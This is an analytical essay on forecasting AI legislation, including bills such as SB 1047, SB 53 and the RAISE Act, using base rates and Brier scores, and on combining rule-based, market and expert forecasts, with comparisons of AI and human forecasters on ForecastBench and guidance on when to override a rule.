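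Denford and colleagues also looked for state traits associated with the success or failure of AI bills. Bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states, and less often in states with stronger business environments. They compared six traits across only 50 states and did not test the patterns on later sessions, so the patterns need checking before forecasters use them as predictors. A state's past passage rate already reflects most of its lasting traits.

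### What sponsors, committees and wording add

Nay tested how much a forecaster can gain by looking at the bill itself. For each of seven Congresses, he trained models on earlier Congresses and used them to forecast the outcome of every bill. One model used only context, such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee seats, and the number of cosponsors. Another used only the text, which it compared with the language of bills that had passed or failed before. A third used both context and text. The baseline was the past passage rate for bills that started in the same chamber.

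| Model | Brier score at introduction | Brier score with the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context and text | 0.029 | 0.021 |

When a bill was introduced, forecasts based on its text alone were no better than the base rate. Context reduced the Brier score by about 11%, and text and context together reduced it by 17%. A model given only the titles scored 0.047, worse than the base rate, partly because it assigned some bills probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

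The results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look because the model's improvement comes partly from information that becomes available late. About 87% of bills never get a second version because they don't advance, so a new version is itself a sign of progress. For a bill that passed, the latest version may be close to the final law.

Eidelman and colleagues used about a million state bills to study an easier question, whether a bill gets "floor action", meaning that it passes its first chamber or at least gets a recorded vote there. Always guessing the more common outcome in each state was right 68% of the time.

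| Information used | Correct |
|---|---|
| More common outcome in the state | 68% |
| Title and short description | 73% |
| Sponsors | 76% |
| Committee and basic facts about the bill | 81% |
| All of these | 86% |
| All of these plus later events, such as committee votes | 94% |

Knowing the sponsors reduces the error rate from 32% to 24%, slightly more than knowing the subject does. Committee information, including whether a sponsor sits on the committee, is more useful than either. These results may slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers tested them on randomly held-out bills, while Nay tested his on later Congresses. The models also predict only whether a bill reaches the floor, and many bills that do still fail.

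The best predictors differ by state. Having sponsors from both parties was among the five most important features in Missouri and Virginia but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Belonging to the majority party mattered a lot in Wisconsin but hardly at all in Texas, where parties were weaker. A score that gives equal weight to the same three or four predictors in every state would therefore work in some legislatures and add little in others.

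### A forecast in stages

A bill's chances rise each time it clears a step. Since it can't become law without clearing them all, a forecaster can calculate its chances at any point as:

Chance of becoming law = share of bills that become law / share of bills that get this far

In Eidelman and colleagues' data, about 41% of bills reach the floor and a little over 30% become law, averaged across states. A bill that has reached the floor therefore has about a 73% chance (30/41) of becoming law. A participant in a 2024 online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, used a base rate of 15% for vetoes by California's governor, which gives a bill sent to the governor an 85% chance of avoiding a veto. The table applies these figures to a California bill.

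| Point reached | Chance of becoming law | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 35% | 0.53 |
| On the floor of the first chamber | 73% | 2.7 |
| Passed by both chambers | 85% | 5.7 |

Reaching the floor from committee multiplies a bill's odds of becoming law by about five, and passing both chambers then doubles them. A New York bill starts at 9%, so raising it to the 73% average for bills that reach the floor would multiply its odds by almost 28. That is probably too much, because the average is taken across states, and a legislature that passes few bills may stop many of them after the first chamber's vote. A forecaster who follows one state closely should use that state's own figures instead of the averages.

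### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Three bills on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, allow a small test of this rule. The first, California's SB 1047, passed the state Senate in May 2024 and the Assembly in late August, so the staged forecast would have risen from 35% to 73% and then 85%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

Forecasters on Manifold did better. Traders in one market there put the chance of a veto at around 50%, when the usual rate was 15%. Participants in the 2024 discussion explained the difference by saying that Newsom was a more visible target than any legislator, and that he cared more about national party leaders because he wanted to be president. In another market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, traders at one point gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without his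 signature.

| Forecast before the decision | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rule | 85% | 0.72 |
| Manifold, first market | about 50% | 0.25 |
| Manifold, second market | 23% | 0.05 |

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows a final forecast of 1% from 118 forecasters, but the question stayed open until September 30, the day after the veto. The forecast may reflect news of the veto, so we can't credit the forecasters with predicting it.

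Newsom's general attitude to AI bills would not have helped predict his veto of SB 1047. He signed 18 other AI bills the same month, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. The traders had reasons specific to this bill, which the staged rule could not take into account.

The other two bills became law in 2025. Newsom signed California's SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* resolved "yes", but we have no price from before the signing, so we can score only the rule. In the table, we apply California's 15% veto rate to New York too and give Brier scores in brackets.

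| Bill | Forecast at introduction | Forecast after both chambers | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 35% (0.12) | 85% (0.72) | No |
| SB 53 | 35% (0.43) | 85% (0.02) | Yes |
| RAISE Act | 9% (0.83) | 85% (0.02) | Yes |
| Average score | 0.46 | 0.26 | |

An average of 0.26 is about what someone would get by forecasting 50% each time. That isn't strong evidence against the rule, because if each of the three bills had an 85% chance of being signed, there would be a 39% chance of at least one veto.

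The scores at introduction are biased against the rule, because these bills are well known partly for reaching a governor's desk. A fairer test also includes bills that didn't get that far. The Future of Privacy Forum lists frontier-model bills in five states in 2025, and only those in California and New York became law that year. If we count one bill per state, the Brier score is 0.26 using each state's own passage rate and 0.32 using MultiState's 12% for all five. Neither beat forecasting 50% for every bill, which scores 0.25. The state rates also include some laws passed after 2025, which a forecaster that year could not have known about.

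Forecasters also had a better starting point than 35% for SB 53. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill on the same subject, SB 1047, a year earlier, so they could have expected a milder version to reach the governor too. They could also look for clues about what Newsom might sign in his message vetoing SB 1047. According to the discussion *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he objected that the bill covered only large models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. SB 53 still concentrated on frontier models, so a forecaster who took the first objection literally might have expected another veto.

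An 85% chance of being signed may be too high for an ambitious AI bill that reaches a governor. Of seven prominent AI bills that reached governors between 2024 and 2026, governors signed five (Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, Texas's HB 149, SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law on frontier models) and vetoed two (SB 1047 and Virginia's HB 2094). Laplace's rule gives the next such bill a 6/9, or 67%, chance of being signed. The list is short and chosen by hand, so it suggests only that the forecast should be lower than for an ordinary bill.

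Written expert forecasts are rare, and most lack probabilities. On July 6, 2026, after Illinois legislators had passed their bill, Brennen wrote that only one state was "poised to enact" a frontier-model law that year. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed Illinois, California and New York as states that had enacted one. If "poised" means a 90% probability, Brennen's Brier score is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the staged rule.

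Experts at MultiState and the NYU center also correctly predicted that companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, would be a major focus for legislators in 2026. By July, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on them and passed 14. The passage rate was still close to the ordinary base rate.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Brennen recounts that some Republican senators tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate rejected it. In November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were seeking support for similar language. That effort did not produce a law either.

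Nay's base rate of 3.6% gives a Brier score of 0.001 for each attempt, and the no-change rule gives a perfect 0. But Nay counted whole bills, while the senators wanted to put a clause into a budget bill that was very likely to pass. The relevant base rate is how often disputed clauses survive in such bills, and nobody seems to have calculated it.

Legislators sometimes replace the whole text of a bill as well. Nay notes that the 906-page Affordable Care Act of 2010 began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed forces. Another health law began as a bill about tsunami warnings. A forecaster who follows only bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title could miss a preemption provision in another bill until just before the vote.

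The estimated chance that a third attempt succeeds depends heavily on the starting assumption. After two failures, Laplace's rule gives 1/4, or 25%. Davidson's more cautious formula, with the first-trial chance set at 1/27 to match Nay's rate, gives 1/29, or 3.4%. The true chance could easily lie between the two, since the backers have powerful support but a single failed negotiation would defeat them.

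The law firm Epstein Becker Green called preemption "unlikely in the near term" in *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026). This is an expert forecast, but we can't score it because it gives no probability or date. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%, and a client deciding whether to pay to comply with state laws might act differently on each.

The wording of a question can also change how it resolves. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to look into withholding broadband money from states with laws they considered onerous. Congress had still passed no preemption statute, so a question about whether it would pass one would resolve "no", while a question about whether the federal government would act against state laws would resolve "yes". By July 1, 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws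 that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks federal pressure may explain some of the drop, though the legislatures of ten states without a new law were still in session.

### Where insiders should do better

Most bills die in committee, so a low forecast is usually right and an insider can add little to it. Sponsors know their bills well but have reasons to sound hopeful. Insiders should have their largest advantage near the end of the process, when a few people negotiate in private and one person makes the final decision.

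That stage can last for months. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it in December after last-minute negotiations. The staged rule would have given the bill an 85% chance of becoming law throughout those six months. Someone in the talks might have known by early December that a deal was close and said 98%.

That insider's knowledge would have improved the Brier score only from 0.02 to almost 0. For SB 1047, an adviser who knew Newsom would veto the bill and gave a 5% chance of signature would have scored 0.003 instead of the rule's 0.72. Because the rule already predicts a signature, inside information improves the forecast most when it points to a veto. The outside traders got much of that improvement without any obvious inside information.

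Governors can also stop bills by threatening a veto before the legislature passes them. MultiState reports that a veto threat ended a 2024 attempt to pass a broad AI bill in Connecticut. Bills stopped this way count as failing in the legislature, so veto rates understate governors' influence. A legislator who privately hears of a veto threat can lower their forecast while the bill still seems to be advancing.

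There appears to be no published record of lobbyists' or legislators' probabilities for AI bills, so nobody knows how large these advantages are. California would be a convenient place to measure them. In September 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described many AI bills awaiting Newsom's decision, including one that would stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Forecasters could ask lobbyists in early September for a probability on every such bill, compare their answers with a constant forecast of 85%, and have the results within weeks.

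### Counting laws and measuring their strength

A forecast that a bill will pass doesn't say what it will require by then. MultiState sorted the 144 AI laws of 2025 by their main effect:

| Type of law | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 67 | 46% |
| Requirements for private AI developers or users | 28 | 20% |
| No requirements, such as setting up a study group | 27 | 19% |
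| Requirements for public bodies only | 22 | 15% |

Only 28 of the year's 1,208 bills, or 2.3%, became laws with specific requirements for private companies that develop or use AI. Many of the bills didn't propose such requirements, so 2.3% isn't the chance that a strict bill will pass. But with so few such laws, the total can mislead someone worried about, or hoping for, strict regulation.

Legislators often weaken bills to get them passed. Texas's HB 149 lost many of its requirements for private companies before it passed. In 2026, Connecticut legislators adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York model, leaving out risk assessments and incident reports. If forecasters predict only whether a bill will pass, weakened bills like these count as successes.

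A law can also become weaker after a governor signs it. In 2026 Colorado greatly reduced the scope of its 2024 AI law. In March, Hochul signed amendments to the RAISE Act that limited its category of large frontier developers to companies with revenue above $500 million. AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026) lists those amendments among newly signed AI laws, so its count includes a measure that narrowed an existing law.

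A forecaster who cares about safety should therefore ask about particular provisions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a bill has an 85% chance of becoming law, and independent audits have a 60% chance of surviving negotiations if it does. The chance of a law with audits is then 0.85 × 0.60, or 51%. Strict provisions do sometimes survive. Illinois's law requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers, according to CCIA (2026), a technology industry group. There is hardly any base rate for whether a provision will survive, and someone close to the negotiations should be able to estimate that probability far better than a statistical rule can.

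### Parliaments and the European Union

Passage rates from Congress or US states don't apply to parliamentary systems. In Britain, a government with a majority can usually pass its own bills and rarely introduces one it expects to lose, while most bills from individual members fail. The main uncertainty about a government AI bill is therefore whether ministers will introduce it. Knowing who sponsors a bill in Britain helps a forecaster more than knowing a state's overall passage rate does in the US.

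The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then negotiate the text. Proposals on major subjects usually pass in some form, but they can take years and change a great deal. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024 with rules for general-purpose AI models that weren't in the original proposal. In 2021, predicting that the act would pass would have been easier than predicting when it would pass or what it would contain.

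## Combining rules, crowds and experts, and deciding when to override

A forecaster who has both a rule and an expert can average their predictions. Before Governor Newsom decided on SB 1047, the staged rule gave the bill an 85% chance of becoming law, and traders in one Manifold market gave it about 50%, for an average of 67.5%. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the average has a Brier score of 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the rule and 0.25 for the traders. Nobody could be sure beforehand that the traders alone would do better. The average also scored better than the mean of the two separate scores, 0.49, and it would still have scored better than their mean if Newsom had signed.

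### Why averaging reduces error

Suppose several forecasters give probabilities pᵢ, their average is p̄, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. Each forecaster's error, pᵢ − o, is the sum of two parts: the distance from the average forecast, pᵢ − p̄, and the average forecast's own error, p̄ − o. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. When we average over the forecasters, the cross term vanishes, because the distances from the average add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives:

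(p̄ − o)² = mean of (pᵢ − o)² − mean of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast therefore equals the mean individual squared error minus the spread among the forecasters.

In an invented example, a base rate gives a 10% chance that a company will break a promise, a group of outsiders gives 20% and an insider gives 60%. The average forecast is 30%. If the company breaks the promise, the squared errors are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.537. The forecasts lie 20, 10 and 30 points from their average, so the spread is (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/3, or 0.047. Subtracting the spread from the mean squared error leaves 0.490, the squared error of the average forecast. If the company keeps the promise, the mean squared error is 0.137 and the average forecast's squared error is 0.090.

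The insider alone would have scored 0.16 if the promise was broken. Averaging the three guarantees only that the forecaster does at least as well as someone who picks one of them at random, which is useful when nobody knows which one to trust.

Averaging forecasts can't fix a mistake that every forecaster shares. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI then solved one. If three of them had said 4%, 5% and 6%, averaging their forecasts would have lowered their error, measured by the Brier score, only from 0.9026 to 0.9025.

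Adding forecasters to a group helps less when they make some of the same mistakes. If the forecasters are equally good, don't tend to guess too high or too low, and have errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has ρ + (1 − ρ)/n times the squared error of one forecast. With an illustrative correlation of 0.6, averaging three forecasts removes 27% of the squared error, averaging ten removes 36%, and averaging more can't remove over 40%.

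Adding weak forecasters can make a team's forecasts worse. In early 2026 Metaculus compared teams of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero means a tie. The top bot scored −4.5 alone, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and much larger teams did worse. In the next contest, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The weaker bots presumably raised the average individual error by more than the greater spread of forecasts reduced the team's error.

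### Means, medians and odds

Besides taking the mean, forecasters can combine forecasts by taking the median (the middle forecast) or by averaging the log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. For the three forecasts above, the odds are 1/9, 1/4 and 3/2. The cube root of their product is 0.347, or a probability of 26%.

| Method | Forecast | Squared error if the promise is broken | Squared error if it is kept |
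|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average log-odds | 26% | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Mean of the three individual errors | | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The guarantee applies only to the mean. If the company breaks its promise, the other two methods do worse than a forecaster picked at random.

The median is a good choice when one person may have misread the question, because how extreme an outlier is doesn't affect it. It worked well in the 2022 tournament, where it was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast. But it would also discount the forecast of the one insider who had seen the plan to break the promise.

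Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts a lot of influence. If the base rate in the example were 1% instead of 10%, the mean would fall only from 30% to 27%, but the log-odds average would fall from 26% to 13%. Because the method multiplies odds together, a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the result 0%, whatever the other forecasts are. This makes the no-change rule, which forecasts 0%, unsuitable for this kind of average. Laplace's rule avoids the problem because it never gives exactly 0%.

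Any of these averages can be too cautious. If three people each have a different good reason to expect a breach, they have more evidence together than any one of them has alone, so the combined forecast should perhaps be higher than any of their individual forecasts. The Good Judgment Project pushed its averaged forecasts away from 50% for this reason, but it had thousands of scored forecasts from which to work out how far. The plain mean is safer for forecasters who don't have such a record.

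The weights are also hard to choose without a track record. Dawes and colleagues mention a business study by Blattberg and Hoch that recommended "50% model and 50% manager", which made sense because the managers had information that the models lacked. Equal weights are a reasonable default for AI safety predictions too.

### Copying a market price

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen. If a contract that pays $1 when the event happens trades at 30 cents, the implied probability is about 30%. Using the current price as the forecast is a fixed rule, even though the price comes from other people's judgment. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically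 biased in some highly consequential areas.

ForecastBench can be used to compare this rule with hundreds of forecasters. The institute behind the 2022 tournament runs it as a test for AI forecasting systems, with 500 questions in each round. Half the questions concern data series such as economic statistics. The other half come from forecasting platforms, and forecasters see the platform's price from ten days before their answers are due.

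*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August, examined 527 entries with enough answered market questions. After a correction for making 527 comparisons at once, 442 did worse than the market price and none did better. The correction matters because some entries will beat the market by luck. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that they may have been equally skilled, and chance alone would put about two of those ahead. Before the correction, two were ahead, a system from the company Cassi AI and the median of 39 superforecasters.

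Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 questions with known answers, and the market had a score of 0.100. The difference of 0.017 has a 95% range from 0.002 to 0.035. Other people had singled out the superforecasters before this analysis, so it is fair to test them separately, which gives a p-value of 0.017. They probably beat the market, but the margin could be anywhere from trivial to about a third of the market's error.

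Dominus describes the benchmark as the price forecasters saw, but the scores use the price on the day the answers were due, which is ten days newer. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price they saw. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 88% score no better than copying the newer price would have, and 75% no better than copying the older one.

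ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. On its index, where always answering 50% scores about 50, the typical result was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the older price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes made the forecast slightly less accurate than the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a company preprint, reached a similar result over 25 rounds. The superforecasters added much more information than the models did, but in only one round.

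Superforecasters also beat a market in a recent election. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market, with one race still uncalled. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and did the scoring itself. In several races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. A general lean toward Democrats could explain much of the gap, so the races provide less evidence than 16 independent tests would.

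Market prices worth copying are often hard to find for AI safety questions. Manifold's 25% probability that a company would pause AI development came from three traders, so it reflected little more than three opinions. A forecaster can still average such a price with a base rate.

### Have AI forecasters caught up with superforecasters?

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

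The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, so a gap of that size would often appear between two equally good forecasters. A comparison with too few questions could also give this result even if one side were better. The institute says the evidence is more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, while the AI systems have kept improving. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters have answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but says the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Some superforecasters had raised the problem of luck before the announcement.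 One, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, expected that with so many AI entries, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

The published scores can also mislead, because figures from different months aren't comparable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) shows superforecasters leading on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 in April and trailing by 75.6 to 76.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traced the drop in their score to the index, which shifts everyone's scores when the pool of questions gets harder.

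Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and its explanation was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system like that can't be used to detect the market's errors. But copying is fine for someone who only wants an accurate number, since it beat most entrants on ForecastBench.

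Contests at Metaculus avoid the main problem, because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions at about the same time and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The ten best bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in early 2026, with a 95% range from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. The summer gap of 0.26 that Wilson reports is far too small to distinguish from zero. Hatch correctly points out that Metaculus' Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, though his company has a commercial interest in the distinction. The evidence now best supports rough parity between the bots and the Pros on short-term questions.

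That doesn't make AI systems good forecasters of AI safety. They shared the humans' low estimate for the Millennium Prize problem. According to Alexander, the institute also tested AI systems around late 2025 on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won an election, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Many of the most useful safety questions are conditional, such as whether incidents would fall if a particular law passed.

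### Is a language model a rule or a judge?

A language model doesn't quite fit the definition of mechanical prediction, because its answers usually have some randomness. The same question might get 20% one time and 35% the next. A forecaster can make the model work more like a fixed rule by keeping the same version and prompt and averaging ten answers.

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, tested language models on the problem Burgess studied in the 1920s. They gave seven models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked how likely each person was to be rearrested. For comparison, they used a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. GPT-5 was more accurate than the statistical model, although nobody had trained it for the task. However, its stated reasons did not reliably explain its predictions.

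The comparison breaks Meehl's requirement that both sides use the same data. GPT-5 read what people said at their hearings, while the statistical model had only administrative records, so GPT-5 may have done better because it had richer information. With seven models and 113 hearings, the best model's result could also be partly due to luck.

In this study GPT-5 was like a rule in that anyone could run it again on the same transcripts, but like an expert it weighed unstructured evidence in a way nobody could write down. Its unreliable explanations are the more serious problem for someone deciding whether to override. A model may justify a forecast of 5% by citing a court case that had no influence on its answer, or that doesn't exist. The forecaster can include the model's number in an average, but should check any fact in its explanation separately.

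The prompt can also introduce a rule that doesn't suit the question. Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible for most political questions but bad advice for AI benchmarks, because their scores rarely stay the same.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best-known case for overriding a rule. A rule predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, so a forecaster should disregard the prediction.

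Suppose the rule gives him a 90% chance of going, or odds of 9 to 1. If people who stay home are 200 times as likely to have broken a leg that day as people who go out, the odds fall to 9 to 200 and the chance to about 4%. (All these figures are invented.) Now suppose his leg is fine, but a friend thinks he sounded tired on the phone. Tired people go to the cinema too, so people who stay home might be only 1.25 times as likely to sound tired as people who go out. The odds then fall to 7.2 to 1 and the chance to 88%. The forecast would hardly change even if the friend told a convincing story about the man's exhausting week.

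The broken leg is a good reason to override the rule because anyone can confirm it, the rule doesn't include it, and its effect is large and well understood. It is also rare, so a forecaster who overrides every third forecast can't be relying only on exceptions like it.

### When experts can adjust the formula

Several researchers have given people a formula's answer and let them change it. According to Dawes and colleagues, the people did worse than the formula alone in the few settings studied. In one study, Goldberg gave experts a simple rule that correctly told psychosis from neurosis about 70% of the time, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule.

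Arkes, Dawes and Christensen tested the same idea with baseball. They told people that 70% of the time, the Most Valuable Player award had gone to the candidate whose team finished higher. Applying this rule to every question would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who didn't both averaged fewer than 14, but those who knew less did better, apparently because they used the rule more often.

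Dawes also tested whether a rule was missing exceptional people. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. Dawes told his colleagues on the admissions committee that the screening had begun, but secretly passed them any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, somebody above the cutoff had a comparable strength, so even an impressive strength that the formula left out did not justify an exception.

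These studies cover only a few settings. The psychiatric and baseball studies show that letting people adjust a rule's predictions isn't enough to improve them. They don't show that experts misuse broken-leg information, because the people in them had little or none that was new. The managers in Blattberg and Hoch's study could contribute something new, and combining their judgment with the model was worthwhile.

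### Which facts justify an override

A leaked decision is close to a broken-leg case if it specifies an action and a date and comes from people with the power to carry it out. One example is a memo saying that a company will end its evaluators' access next month. A leaked complaint that the evaluators are a nuisance doesn't qualify, because employees probably also complain at companies that keep their evaluators. An insider's confidence doesn't qualify either, because it may reflect loyalty as much as knowledge.

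A new law can make past cases irrelevant. If Congress required embedded evaluators, a forecaster should stop using the record of voluntary promises and ask how often companies obey similar laws. The forecaster would still need to check when the law takes effect and which companies it covers. If a politician has only announced a bill, the forecaster should change the forecast only as much as the bill's chance of passing justifies.

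Adjusting a forecast for a change in what counts as an incident takes more arithmetic than judgment. Suppose the AI Incident Database stopped accepting near misses, and 30% of last year's entries were near misses (an invented figure). The growth rule's forecast for 2026 would fall from 562 incidents to 393. This corrects the rule, and any two people who make the correction should get the same number.

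The override in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is less convincing. Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, and they gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty. He set the forecasts aside because the question seemed unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well, though he admitted that doing so was "a bad look".

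His doubt is reasonable, since nobody has tested these systems on many questions of this kind, but it isn't a reason to think their forecast is too low rather than too high. He also noted that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI progress, but a treaty depends on governments. A draft text or a date for talks would have been a better reason to raise the forecast.

Dramatic news can also look like a reason to override a rule. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders shifted towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had not signalled that it would stop, and that they were right. The company chose this example, but the distinction between dramatic news and a change in policy is useful for AI. After a frightening incident, a forecaster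 should look for signs that the people who make the decision have changed their plans.

A strict test will sometimes reject a correct hunch. One reason people expected Newsom to veto SB 1047 was that he wanted to be president. He presumably also wanted that when he signed other bills, so his ambition didn't set this bill apart and would fail the test. A forecaster who followed the test would still have benefited from the traders' hunch by averaging the market price with the staged rule.

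### A procedure for overriding

1. Write down the rule's forecast, its inputs and the date before reading arguments about the case.
2. State the overriding fact in one sentence, with its source, and check that the rule doesn't already include it.
3. Write down the forecast that would be right if the fact is true and has the expected effect, then move only part of the way towards it.
4. Save both forecasts, and score both when the answer is known.

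The size of the move in step 3 depends on g, the chance that the fact is true and has the expected effect:

Final forecast = rule's forecast + g × (override forecast − rule's forecast)

Here d is the gap between the rule's forecast and the override forecast, and g is the probability that the fact behind the override is as good as it looks. If it is, the override forecast is right, and otherwise the rule's forecast is right. Ignoring the fact then adds an average of g × d² to the Brier score, and moving all the way to the override forecast adds (1 − g) × d², so a full override is better than none only if g is above 50%. Moving a fraction g of the way adds g × (1 − g) × d², which is less than either. A forecaster with no record of past overrides could start with g at 50% for any fact that isn't public and confirmed.

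For example, the equal-weight score gave a 62% chance that Anthropic's embedded evaluators will still have employee-like access on December 31, 2027. Suppose a group of outsiders says 70% and an insider says 90%. The mean of the three forecasts is 74%. The forecaster decided in advance to weight them equally, so this average is itself a rule, and the forecaster records 74% first.

Suppose that in October 2027 a newspaper publishes a memo in which Anthropic's leaders decide to end the access on December 1. (The memo and the figures that follow are invented.) None of the three forecasts reflects it. If the memo is real and the company carries out the plan, there is perhaps a 5% chance that some remaining arrangement counts as a "yes".

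The forecaster has overridden a rule ten times before because of leaked plans, and the companies carried out seven of those plans. Laplace's rule gives g = (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%. The final forecast is 74% + 0.67 × (5% − 74%), or 28%.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if access continues | Brier score if it ends | Expected score if 28% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 74% | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
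| Full override | 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Partial override | 28% | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The full override will score best if the access ends and worst if Anthropic reverses the plan after a public outcry, so one result can't show whether the adjustment was the right size. But if overrides typically move the forecast this far and g is about right, about 15 of them would be enough to show with reasonable confidence that they beat the rule. Smaller adjustments would require many more.

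If the record shows that one kind of fact keeps improving the forecasts, the forecaster should add it to the rule. Dawes and colleagues recommend doing this with anything experts believe a formula has missed. The staged rule for AI bills, for instance, could include whether the governor has publicly threatened a veto. With enough past threats on record, the forecaster could use the share of threatened bills that became law anyway, instead of making a fresh guess about each bill.
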